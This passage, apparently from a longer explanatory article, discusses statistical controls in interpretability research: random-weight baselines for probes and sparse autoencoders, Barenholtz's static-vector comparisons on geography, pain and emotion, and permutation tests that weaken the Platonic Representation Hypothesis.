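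When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, every representation predicted that continent's coordinates worse than guessing their average. Success on randomly chosen places therefore depends heavily on the probe having seen other places in the same region, which weakens the case that the decoding reveals a map of the world. The article vectors also had an advantage, because they came with the correct identity of each place and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Pythia's median error was half that of the article vectors, although both explained the same share of the variance, so whether static vectors "match" a language model depends on the measure.

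Barenholtz ran similar comparisons for pain and emotion. Static vectors separated sentences about pain from controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for language models. The language models' figures came from the best of many layers, but the models were also much better at telling pain from intense positive experiences. For emotions, Barenholtz used stories whose writer had been told never to name the emotion. Static vectors still picked the right one of 12 emotions 41% to 51% of the time, against 8% by chance. Banning the emotion word therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary.

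### Networks that have learned nothing

Another way to find out what a method detects is to run it on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for multiple tests. The paper does something similar with a randomly initialised BERT. It averages the token vectors of 300 film-review sentences, computes principal components in each layer, and correlates them with sentiment. Some of the correlations have p < 0.05, although according to the paper they would probably not survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

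A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average partly reflects which words occurred, and words such as "terrible" do predict sentiment. A label-shuffling test could correctly find an association even though the network has learned nothing. The appropriate null hypothesis for a claim about learning is that the trained network does no better than randomised copies of it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, testing probes this way eliminates some findings and substantially reduces the size of others.

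In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. To score an SAE direction, they had one language model describe what activates it, and a scoring model use the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text are the ones that activate it. Many researchers had treated high scores as a sign that SAEs recover what a model has learned.

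In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, and the scores fell almost to chance. The method therefore needs consistent input, but not a trained network, to produce high scores. Random copies of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers. That finding evidently doesn't extend to larger models.

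The descriptions may be accurate, because a random network can have a direction that is active only on the word "river", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activation spreads over different tokens. The measure is an entropy, as in the work on compression valleys, but each $p_i$ is now token $i$'s share of the total activation in the texts that activate the direction most. A direction active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. The entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. So the trained networks did contain something the random ones lacked, but the usual score failed to detect it.

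### Similarity between models

Permutation tests have also changed a conclusion about whether different models represent the world alike. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' representations become more similar as the models grow more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can appear more similar even if they are not. Greater width inflates raw similarity scores such as uncorrected CKA. Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers from two models, and deeper models have more pairs.

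Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, taking one from each model, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores of unrelated layers varied independently around the same average, the highest of 144 scores would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above that average, and the highest of 2,304 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favours deeper models.

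*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a correction for both effects. The null hypothesis is that the two models' representations are unrelated input by input. In each shuffle, the analyst mismatches the two models' inputs, as in the shuffled-pairs control for averaging, using the same mismatch in every layer. After each shuffle, the analyst finds the best-matching pair of layers. The real best match must exceed nearly all the shuffled ones, so the threshold accounts for the advantage of having many layers.

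After a calibration of this kind, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found little evidence that the overall geometry of models converges. The earlier results came largely from differences in width and depth. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained significant, so the paper proposes the weaker hypothesis that models converge only on these local relationships.
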